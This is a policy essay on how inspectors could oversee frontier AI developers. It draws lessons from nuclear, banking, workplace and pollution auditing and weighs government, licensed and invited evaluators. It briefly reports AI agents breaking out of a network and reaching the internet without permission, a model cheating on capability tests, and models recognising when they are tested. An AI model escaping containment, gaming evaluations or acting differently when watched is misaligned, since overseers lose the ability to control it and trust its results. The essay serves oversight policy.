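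A resident inspector from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts the day in the control room, where the operators explain the state of the plant, according to a guide posted by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The inspector then attends the plant's daily planning meeting and reports to the NRC's regional office. The inspector might spend the rest of the day watching a pump test, reading the operators' log, or checking that the plant has fixed a fault it recorded last month. Residents also take safety complaints from employees and sometimes come in at night or at weekends. Their assessments go into public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

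The access rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the plant to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of its regular employees, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules. The plant must also provide, free of charge, an office where nobody can see or overhear them. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be letting inspectors open a log without alerting the team that produced it.

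Residents cannot shut a plant down themselves. They raise a problem with the operators and with their own managers, and the NRC decides whether to take enforcement action. To keep them independent, the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from socializing with plant employees. They also occasionally inspect other sites, which the NRC says makes them more objective.

### Inside a large bank

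Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, and in 2014 it had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest.

Bank examiners spend much more time reading than nuclear inspectors do. Large banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business lines and risk controls. The examiners also meet managers regularly and ask how they became comfortable with particular decisions. Each year they choose a few subjects to examine in depth, and sometimes they ask several banks the same question at once to spot outliers. Supervisors commonly rotate to another bank within about five years, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

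In 2023, a bank examiner who found a weakness usually started with a written demand to fix it, called a "matter requiring attention". If the bank was slow, supervisors could lower its rating, which could stop it from buying other companies. They could then negotiate an agreement with the bank, and finally issue a formal order or a fine. Most of these steps were confidential, so customers and investors seldom knew how far a dispute had gone.

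### What happened when the bank supervisors left

The clearest evidence on bank supervision comes from the relocation of a regional supervisor's office. In the 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mostly for homes. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they split almost 500 thrifts between them.

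*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with similar thrifts elsewhere that had the same rules but had kept their supervisors. The move had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts, so it created a natural experiment. Thrifts that lost their supervisors put more of their assets into risky real estate, such as construction loans. After allowing for local conditions, the share of assets in these investments rose by an average of about 3.5 percentage points more than elsewhere, and the gap had passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The average thrift's net worth was only about 3.5% of its assets, so even modest losses on the extra loans could have ruined it.

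Arkansas thrifts also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state produced much oil, so the oil boom and bust in Texas is unlikely to explain the result. Commercial banks in the same district had a different supervisor and showed no such change. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) also report that the district's thrifts were more likely to fail, and that their failures cost the government insurance fund more, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

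At the start of 1986, the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, even though they knew nothing about these particular thrifts. Their findings also led to more than 500 criminal referrals.

The district had two kinds of staff. Examiners checked the accounts for technical compliance and could not ask a thrift to correct anything. Supervisors could judge the quality of its loans and managers, and press its board for changes. The move removed nearly all the supervisors. The number of examinations also fell by 28%, and many were cut to less than a day, so the study can't show whether the loss of supervisors or the reduction in examinations did more damage. But a government that sent AI developers only auditors who check technical compliance would be relying on the kind of staff the district still had after the move.

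Other studies mostly agree that supervisory attention matters. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares the top-ranked banks in each region, which get more supervisory attention, with similar banks that rank lower in theirs. The closely watched banks held less risky loans and were less sensitive to industry downturns, without lower growth or profit. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied differences in strictness during the 2008 financial crisis. Strict supervisors made troubled banks admit more losses and closed them sooner, which saved the insurance fund money, but strictness could also reduce lending. An AI inspectorate would probably face a similar trade-off, because strictness could delay models.

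### What random workplace visits achieved

Inspectors often visit workplaces after an accident, and injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop an inspection caused. Between 1996 and 2006, California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The margins of error are wide, at about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs, if the paper gives them on a logarithmic scale, as it appears to. In testimony to a House subcommittee under the same title, Levine (2012) said that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.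 He also said that 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

Levine called randomised trials of this kind the "gold standard", which slightly oversells the study. The researchers knew which firms the lottery had picked but not which others had been in it, so they had to choose comparison firms by industry, region and size. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the paper's causal evidence as moderate.

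A later study of federal inspections, properly randomized across 13,251 workplaces, found a smaller effect. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded it, each inspection cut injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 4% over four years. The result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 of these injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

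*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the final paper on a federal inspection lottery, estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. Part of the difference probably comes from the comparison group. Inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over, which makes inspections look less useful unless researchers adjust for it. The paper also estimates that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

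These inspectors came, looked and left. None of them had a desk at the workplace, and the results still lasted for years.

### Why nobody can measure the nuclear residents

Every nuclear plant has resident inspectors, so researchers can't compare plants with and without them. Safety has improved. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper for the NRC's commissioners, reports that events which could have led towards a serious accident fell by about 60% in 25 years. King credits better equipment and maintenance, among other things. Inspectors may have pushed plants to make some of those improvements, but the trend alone can't establish that.

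The NRC treated the good record as a reason to inspect less. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, with others already under way, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two reactors had been getting 2,012 hours a year. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections in mature areas such as security "don't yield a lot of safety benefit". An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, although the employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

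If inspectors find little, the plants may be safe without them or because of them. To find out which, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the commissioners ordered a review of the combined effect of this and other rule changes, and said that inspections could increase again if safety declined. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter questioning whether the NRC had adequately evaluated those combined effects.

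The cuts affected specialists who travel from regional offices. The NRC kept both residents at every plant because it valued daily observation and a quick response to events.

### Davis-Besse, Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the water.

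The corrosion went on for years while resident inspectors were on site with all the access they needed. Photographs the plant took in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but Congress's audit office found in 2004 that NRC inspectors were not trained to recognise what such deposits meant. In late 2001 staff at NRC headquarters suspected cracked nozzles and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense played a large part in that decision. The owner's nuclear subsidiary later accepted responsibility for false statements to the NRC and paid $28 million.

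The case of Boeing's 737 MAX is closer to a failure of access. The Federal Aviation Administration authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. The MAX had new software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor, even a faulty one, indicated that the plane was about to stall. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

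The FAA had the right to examine the software, but it had handed much of the approval work to Boeing. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about how the software worked to judge it independently, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about it. The FAA had given up the routine contact through which its engineers might have noticed the change, and a right to see documents is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is something new to ask about. The NRC is moving in the same direction. By 2028 nuclear plants will run their own security drills, with the NRC watching, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

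Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, had access and a fair amount of skill, but they mainly lacked the will to act on incomplete evidence. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's examiners lowered its management rating and began preparing an enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors did not fully grasp how vulnerable the bank was and did not push the bank hard enough to fix the problems they found. Staff described pressure in earlier years to gather more evidence before acting.

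Japanese regulators made a worse version of the same mistake at Fukushima. Independent inspectors found safety problems at the plant before the 2011 meltdown, but the regulators in effect let the plant police itself, according to Nilsen.

Each of these failures could happen at an AI developer. An inspector might have read OpenAI's June alert and, like the on-call staff, decided that the test could go on. Another might have objected, then waited six months for a lawyer to approve the letter. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, concluded that a regime works less well if the agency's capacity, the requirements, the checks or the enforcement is weak. Giving inspectors a right of entry helps only with the checks.

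### Does the inspector need a desk?

Michael Bennett argues that people who want resident inspectors at AI companies focus on the wrong feature. Bennett thinks good supervision depends on a right to demand almost any information, continuous attention instead of scheduled visits, a team that works on one company long enough to understand it, and the discretion to act on what it learns. Where the team is based is a practical matter. Reactors have valves and pumps that somebody has to look at, but supervising a bank mostly involves records and conversations, and British regulators generally do it without permanently basing staff there. Bennett expects AI to be more like banking, and would send supervisors on site mainly to study a model's internals, for security reasons.

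Bennett's reasons are good. Companies can learn to satisfy a fixed report while ignoring its purpose, and a scheduled audit could miss problems with internal models between releases. There are also few enough frontier developers that a government could afford a team for each.

Davis-Besse supports the claim that having inspectors on site is not enough. But its resident inspectors also had information rights, continuous contact and years to get to know the plant, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had most of what Bennett asks for, so his conditions were not sufficient either. The Boeing case fits his argument better, since FAA engineers who followed every change to the software would have had a real chance of stopping it, wherever they worked.

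The thrift and workplace studies pose another problem for Bennett. In both, outsiders who stayed only briefly made a difference, so long knowledge of one company can't always be essential. But their job was easier, because a construction loan shows up in a thrift's accounts and anyone who knows saws can see that a guard is missing. METR's shifting view of the bottlenecks at Anthropic suggests that an AI developer is harder to understand.

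There is also some direct evidence that working on site helps inspectors. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises Beyhaghi, Chae, Curti and Gerlach's study of the ratings that examiners give banks. The ratings largely reflect public data, but examiners add some private insight, and they add more when they examine on site and work close to the bank. King reports that findings at nuclear plants reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. Inspectors probably missed more faults that year, though the plants may have had fewer.

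Bennett's exception for security may also cover more of the work than he expects. Raw transcripts, unreleased models and training records are most of what an inspector would want to examine at an AI developer, and all of them are risky to send elsewhere. A law could put the information rights first and add a private office with a terminal on the company's network, as the nuclear rule does. Inspectors would not need to work there every day, but they should be allowed to, particularly in the weeks before a release or after a serious alert.

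### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear inspector can hold a plant to its licence and to extensive rules. Even so, King found that the NRC's regional offices used to record very different numbers of minor findings. The gap was widest in 2013 and narrowed after the agency trained its inspectors to apply the threshold consistently. Bank examiners also use considerable judgement, and Tomy (2026), discussing the study of bank ratings, asked what causes this discretion and what its consequences are. AI inspectors would have much more discretion, because nobody has agreed how safe a model must be. They could still check facts, but a company would know that they had less basis for telling it that its evidence was not good enough.

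AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. The average American plant is about 42 years old, and the NRC now plans to send its engineering team once every three years. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026. A resident inspector's knowledge of a reactor can stay useful for years, while an AI inspector's knowledge would start to go out of date within months. The lasting benefit of workplace visits may not carry over to AI, because a developer may replace its test environment before the next model, whereas a guard rail installed for an inspector stays in place.

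The number of inspectors need not be large. Two residents at each of the five or so developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would make ten people, and teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would make 75 to 100. Both totals are smaller than the NRC's number of resident inspectors. Finding people with the right skills would be much harder. The NRC can recruit from the Navy and has its own technical training centre in Tennessee, and it still struggles. According to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the NRC's staff shrank by about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the NRC special powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used them only for bonuses to 18 people, worth $335,000 in total. An AI inspectorate would have to compete with much richer employers and would have no equivalent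 of the Navy to recruit from.

The other large difference is that AI inspectors would learn secrets they could take to a competitor, such as a training method. Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors move on after some years so that they don't grow too friendly with the people they oversee. In AI, this standard protection could spread secrets, because an inspector who moved from OpenAI to Google would know a good deal that is useful to Google. Moving inspectors to a headquarters job for a year or two in between would help, because most technical secrets in AI lose value quickly.

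It would also be very difficult to prove that AI inspectors were working. The federal workplace study covered more than 13,000 workplaces and measured a common kind of harm, yet its main result still fell just short of the usual statistical standard. No such study is possible with five companies and disasters that may never happen. An inspectorate could instead count warning signs, as the NRC does, such as agents reaching the internet without permission or alerts that staff wrongly dismissed. The count would probably go up at first. Levine told Congress that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the government fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The rates rose because the factories had started recording the injuries, not because they had become twice as dangerous.

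## Who should inspect, who chooses them and who pays

Government employees inspect America's reactors and large banks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the White House accord and Illinois's law, the people who inspect AI developers would work for private organisations, and the developer would usually choose them. Most of the argument over these plans is about who should employ the inspectors, but the best experimental evidence, from pollution audits in India, is about who chooses and pays them.

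### Government inspectors

A government inspector answers to elected politicians, and the company cannot end the visit. Leicht prefers private evaluators for now but gives a good reason to want some public authority: if AI development outruns the government, "a handful of companies are the only ones in control" and everyone else lives with the consequences.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, company accounts, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where people understood the risks poorly, and where auditors had to see sensitive information. Governments also tended to do more where a few firms dominated the market, because fewer audits were needed. Private firms did most of the auditing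 of company accounts and radio equipment.

Stein and colleagues conclude from this pattern that a company should choose its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the test is standardised. Otherwise the auditor should be a public body or a specialist appointed by one. They reason that companies rehire auditors for being lenient, while the state rehires them for good work. For AI, they propose that officials or their appointees run grey-box and white-box tests for the gravest risks. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security and run simpler black-box tests.

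The rule describes what governments already do, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nine regimes work. They cite aviation as an example of heavy public involvement, but the FAA let Boeing approve much of its own aircraft.

The incidents of 2026 also cast doubt on how the paper divides audits between public bodies and private firms. It assigns governance audits to private firms partly because such audits rarely involve information that would harm the public if it leaked. But the decision to carry on after OpenAI's alert of 27 June was a governance decision, and an auditor would have had to read logs of agents breaking out of a network to judge it. Under the paper's own rule, a public body or someone it appoints should do that audit.

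The usual objection to government inspectors is that they lack skill. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected organisations, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Leicht thinks CAISI has talented staff but that the administration is unlikely to trust it fully. He also expects that safety staff would stop talking in their Slack channel if officials joined it. That may be true at first, but staff at nuclear plants do take safety complaints to resident inspectors. OpenAI's dismissals in October gave its staff a reason to be careful with private evaluators too.

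Officials in the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department all want a say over AI, and Leicht points out that if one department builds expertise but another gets the authority, the expertise may be wasted. Congress could prevent this by naming the responsible agency in law, as the FRONTIER Act would. An executive order could also name one, but only until the next reshuffle.

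The most serious objection is political. Leicht notes that Americans rightly criticise China for placing party officials inside private companies, and he does not want the United States to do something similar. In September, Trump rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on social media for pledging to slow AI development. Later that month he told reporters that Amodei "has been fantastic" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). If the president could fire the head of an inspectorate at will, it might have treated Anthropic harshly one week and leniently the next. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the head a fixed term, staffing the office with career officials and requiring a calendar of visits, which would also help to satisfy the courts.

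### Licensed private verifiers

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act's IVOs goes back to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar plan. The government sets the results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private bodies to work out how to test for them. Developers that opt in must get an IVO's certificate, and in return they receive some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that fails to deliver the results can lose its licence.

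Freedman argues that this would keep politics out of establishing the facts about a model. Politicians would still decide how safe is safe enough, but they would not design the tests. IVOs would compete, so each would have a reason to develop better methods, and they could pay higher salaries than an agency. The Hadfield and Clark version also lets an IVO impose penalties on a developer, which Fathom's does not. The FRONTIER Act keeps the licences but makes the assessments compulsory for the largest developers.

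Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares this market to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If someone at the agency thought the bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified these agencies, as it would certify IVOs. A strict agency lost business at once, while any penalty for bad ratings was about a decade away and was never going to threaten the agency's survival.

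Scholl adds that governments may be unwilling to withdraw an IVO's licence. After customers abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen over the Enron scandal, governments avoided closing other large firms because so few remained. If three IVOs served the five or so largest AI developers, withdrawing one licence could leave one or two developers without an assessor. Customers might not do much to push developers towards strict IVOs either. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because a fire would endanger them, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers, so some buyers might prefer the developer with the least demanding IVO.

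Letting a developer choose its IVO can make approval of a doubtful model more likely even if every IVO is honest. Suppose three IVOs weigh the evidence differently, and each has a 30% chance of approving a doubtful model, independent of the others. A developer that could sound out all three and hire the most favourable would find at least one willing to approve the model 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

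The FRONTIER Act provides for direct reports to the government and extra assessments, which the rating system lacked. These defences would deter an IVO from flattering its client if officials could tell a flattering report from an accurate one. Without a right to enter the company, officials would mostly have to judge from the paperwork.

### Evaluators whom companies invite

The White House would rather leave the arrangements to the industry. An official told Axios that the companies have the most expertise and, if they think the situation is dire, "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). This approach has a large advantage over the others because it already exists. Every published finding from inside Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 came from work done at the company's invitation.

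On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect reasoning behind any attempt. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI picked well but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI gives each group the access it thinks that group's evaluation needs, while the METR team at Anthropic has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff.

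Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such measures are good but depend only on the companies' goodwill. The writer SE Gyges argues that METR cannot check Anthropic. Some of the known facts suggest that METR is independent, and others suggest that it is not.

METR refuses fees from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that spends heavily on studying risks from AI. METR discloses that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In these respects it is more independent than a company's financial auditor, who depends on clients' fees.

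METR's personal ties are much closer. It began as a team inside a research centre run by Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended. In a field this small, a rule against any connection would exclude most of the people who can do the work, but evaluators should disclose such connections to the public before journalists find them.

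METR also depends on the developers for free use of their models. Anthropic bars its evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Large-scale free use looks rather like operational dependence, though METR could probably afford to pay. The free use during the OpenAI investigation was worth about $400,000, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

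The pressure evaluators describe has more to do with access than money. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two auditor laws, has heard evaluators say "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," Jefferson Public Radio reported. METR still published its view that Anthropic's risk report understated the pace of the company's research, but outsiders can't see which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

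The 200 or so researchers who signed the September letter on standards want companies to admit several groups with full editorial control, each with the same access as the companies' own safety staff. This would help because one group might ask questions that another had left out, but the company would still decide whom to admit.

### Private evaluators with the government behind them

Leicht's proposal would address that last problem by having the government secure the access. He would send private evaluators rather than officials because they already have the skill and know how the developers work. They also belong to no department, so their expertise would remain available whichever agency wins control of AI. He also argues that they would have little power of their own, so the government would have to make a separate decision, and answer for it, to get anything changed.

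Evaluators who get on well with a company may go easy on it. Leicht argues that this is a bigger problem while companies choose whether to be evaluated, because evaluators with government-guaranteed access can annoy a company without losing that access. He still expects some blind spots, and suggests rotating evaluators and bringing in more organisations.

This is a good answer to the pressure Saurous described, but it makes the evaluators depend on the White House, which is not neutral about them. Eastland reports that officials have distrusted the best-qualified groups because of their links to effective altruism, whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. A president who can phone a company to get an evaluator in can also phone to ask for a friendlier evaluator. Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, has already suggested giving the job to the programmer John Carmack, and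 others in Washington prefer ordinary contractors to the nonprofits.

Leicht accepts that someone in government must oversee the evaluators, so the government would still need to build some expertise of its own. One option is to turn evaluators into federally funded research centres, nonprofits that work mainly for the government under long contracts. Another is a self-regulatory body in which the industry agrees on standards and names suitable evaluators. Leicht reports that many observers expect such a body to be weak, partly because participants who doubt the risks would water down the standards.

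He also admits there may be too few evaluators. In his view, METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, and Apollo is making progress towards it. He thinks it would be unreasonable to ask the government to rely on one group never making a mistake.

### The case against any outside audit

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The evaluators' own results give this some support. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. Models often recognise when they are being tested, and the field has no agreed standard for an audit. If the science is this weak, an official certificate could persuade the public that a model has been shown to be safe when it hasn't.

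That is a strong argument against certifying models as safe, but it does not apply to most of the work auditors would do inside a company. An auditor who checks who dismissed an alert, when a partner first got access, or how many times the developer ran a test is doing something closer to bookkeeping. Sacks's own side has also moved toward accepting outside auditors. Trump endorsed them at a White House lunch on 29 September, which Sacks attended.

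People who want much tougher rules have a different objection. The forum essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, when they should have to show that it is safe. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) makes a milder complaint, that outside testing achieves little if the company can ignore the results. An evaluator with a narrow task and a short deadline can lend respectability to a decision the company has already made. But a government that put the burden of proof on the company would still need someone to check the proof, so the objection is a reason to have auditors judge whether the company has shown that its system is safe.

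Requiring inspections by law can weaken cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. METR's invited visits went well partly because staff wanted to help. A sensible law would set a minimum and leave companies free to invite further inspection.

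### Inspectors from a rival state

The most intrusive proposal would instead check that countries keep an agreement to slow AI down. Under Whole-Lab Inspection, described in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading developers. They would have broad physical access, could question staff, and could read, but not alter, company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also use AI to search the records. To enforce a ban on AI systems designing their successors, they would check what computing jobs were for, starting with those that use the most computing power.

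AI Frontiers argues that people could check compliance with such an agreement now, although many think it must wait for devices that can verify computing work without revealing secrets. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Most AI companies already log their experiments, so letting inspectors see the logs is largely a matter of granting permission. To find projects a country had hidden, inspectors could compare chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power in declared projects, then look at satellite images and electricity use.

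Developers would object that such inspections hand their trade secrets to a rival. The proposal's answer is that a determined state can already steal most of them, through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. That is probably true of many individual secrets, but a thief gets fragments and cannot be sure they are complete, while an inspector could read the whole code repository. The proposal's answer would be weaker if developers improved their security, because theft would then reveal even less compared with inspection.

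The comparison with warheads also makes the plan look more workable than it is. Inspectors can count warheads, but they would have to judge whether a training run improved safety or general ability, and the other side's inspectors might judge strictly to slow a competitor down. On the other hand, a Chinese inspector in San Francisco would have no reason to be lenient to be invited back, so there would be little risk of capture by the company.

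The plan needs domestic inspectors in any case because, according to AI Frontiers, a country would set up inspection at home first and then offer it to the other side. Elon Musk suggested a lighter version in September, in which American and Chinese developers would review each other's models. Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely because the companies compete fiercely.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

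In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the most polluting types of plant must have a private firm audit their emissions every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with 473 plants and the state's pollution regulator.

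The researchers picked about half of the plants by lottery, assigned their auditors at random and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers with no connection to the auditor then repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives must have caused most of the improvement.

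The plants' average emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely plants differ. The cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The trial changed several things at once, so its results do not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the pool or the repeated readings. It still answers one of Scholl's objections, that assigning IVOs at random would destroy the competition meant to improve testing. In Gujarat the auditors stopped competing to please clients, and a bonus gave them a reason to get the readings right.

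### Assigning auditors to AI developers

California may try something similar. In November a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state license auditors and be able to revoke a licence for lack of independence or skill. It also recommended that the state consider having officials assign evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. The panel included Gillian Hadfield, one of the inventors of the IVO market, in which developers choose their verifiers.

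Assignment would help METR more than a pool would. METR takes no fees, so its difficulty is being invited back. If a company had to admit whichever auditor the state sent, it could not punish a frank report by withholding the next invitation. A pool matters more for commercial firms, which need the income and may soon be auditing developers under the White House accord. But a pool would not be enough if such a firm also sold consulting to the developer, a conflict that Stein and colleagues say is common even among government-appointed auditors. The state would have to forbid that separately.

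The Gujarat scheme would work less well for AI developers than for smokestacks, partly because nobody can remeasure a judgement that a risk is "very low" the way engineers can repeat a dust reading a week later. A second team could still recheck facts such as the number of runs in the computing logs or the dates of access. It could also plant a known fault in a test model and see whether the auditor finds it.

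A lottery also suits AI less well because it works well with hundreds of plants and dozens of similar auditors, whereas AI has about five very large developers and a handful of evaluators with different skills. Sending Goodfire, which studies models' internals, to assess a biology safeguard would be a waste. Officials could draw at random among the evaluators qualified for a particular task and, when only one is qualified, publish their reasons for choosing it.

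Someone also has to choose the auditor's questions. In Gujarat, the regulator decided what auditors measured. At OpenAI in July, the company negotiated the seven questions with the investigators and fixed the dates they covered. A state that assigned the auditor but left the terms to be negotiated could get an honest report on the wrong subject. California should therefore set the questions too, or at least a minimum list.

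Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The California panel proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay their auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than to auditors. The surcharge would also raise the price of a thorough audit more than that of a cursory one. A levy on each developer's AI spending would raise the money without discouraging developers from buying more auditing.

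### How many people, and how much money

METR has six people inside Anthropic. Apollo will have six at OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work. A Federal Reserve team of 15 to 20 people at a large bank does 15 to 20 person-years of work every year. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, called the Anthropic arrangement "a pilot" and said the test is whether the number of evaluators grows as the models improve.

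IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support, and its budget adds roughly 30% for overheads, contracts and computing. At those rates, an inspection team the size of a bank's would cost $6.8 million to $9.1 million a year for each developer.

CAISI has about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, according to IFP. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated $10 million of that, out of $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Gates and Szakal (2026) told NIST's advisers in June that the administration has asked for $28 million for 2027, while seeking to cut NIST's total laboratory budget (*NIST Budget Update*). IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year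 to do a minimal version of its present job and $84 million to do all of it. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

The table shows how many bank-sized teams each sum would pay for if it went on nothing else.

| Money | Amount | Bank-sized teams |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's budget, 2026 | $15 million | About 2 |
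| Request for CAISI, 2027 | $28 million | 3 or 4 |
| METR's fundraising, six months of 2026 | $71 million | 7 to 10 |
| IFP's fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | 9 to 12 |
| Great American AI Act draft, per year | $100 million | 11 to 14 |

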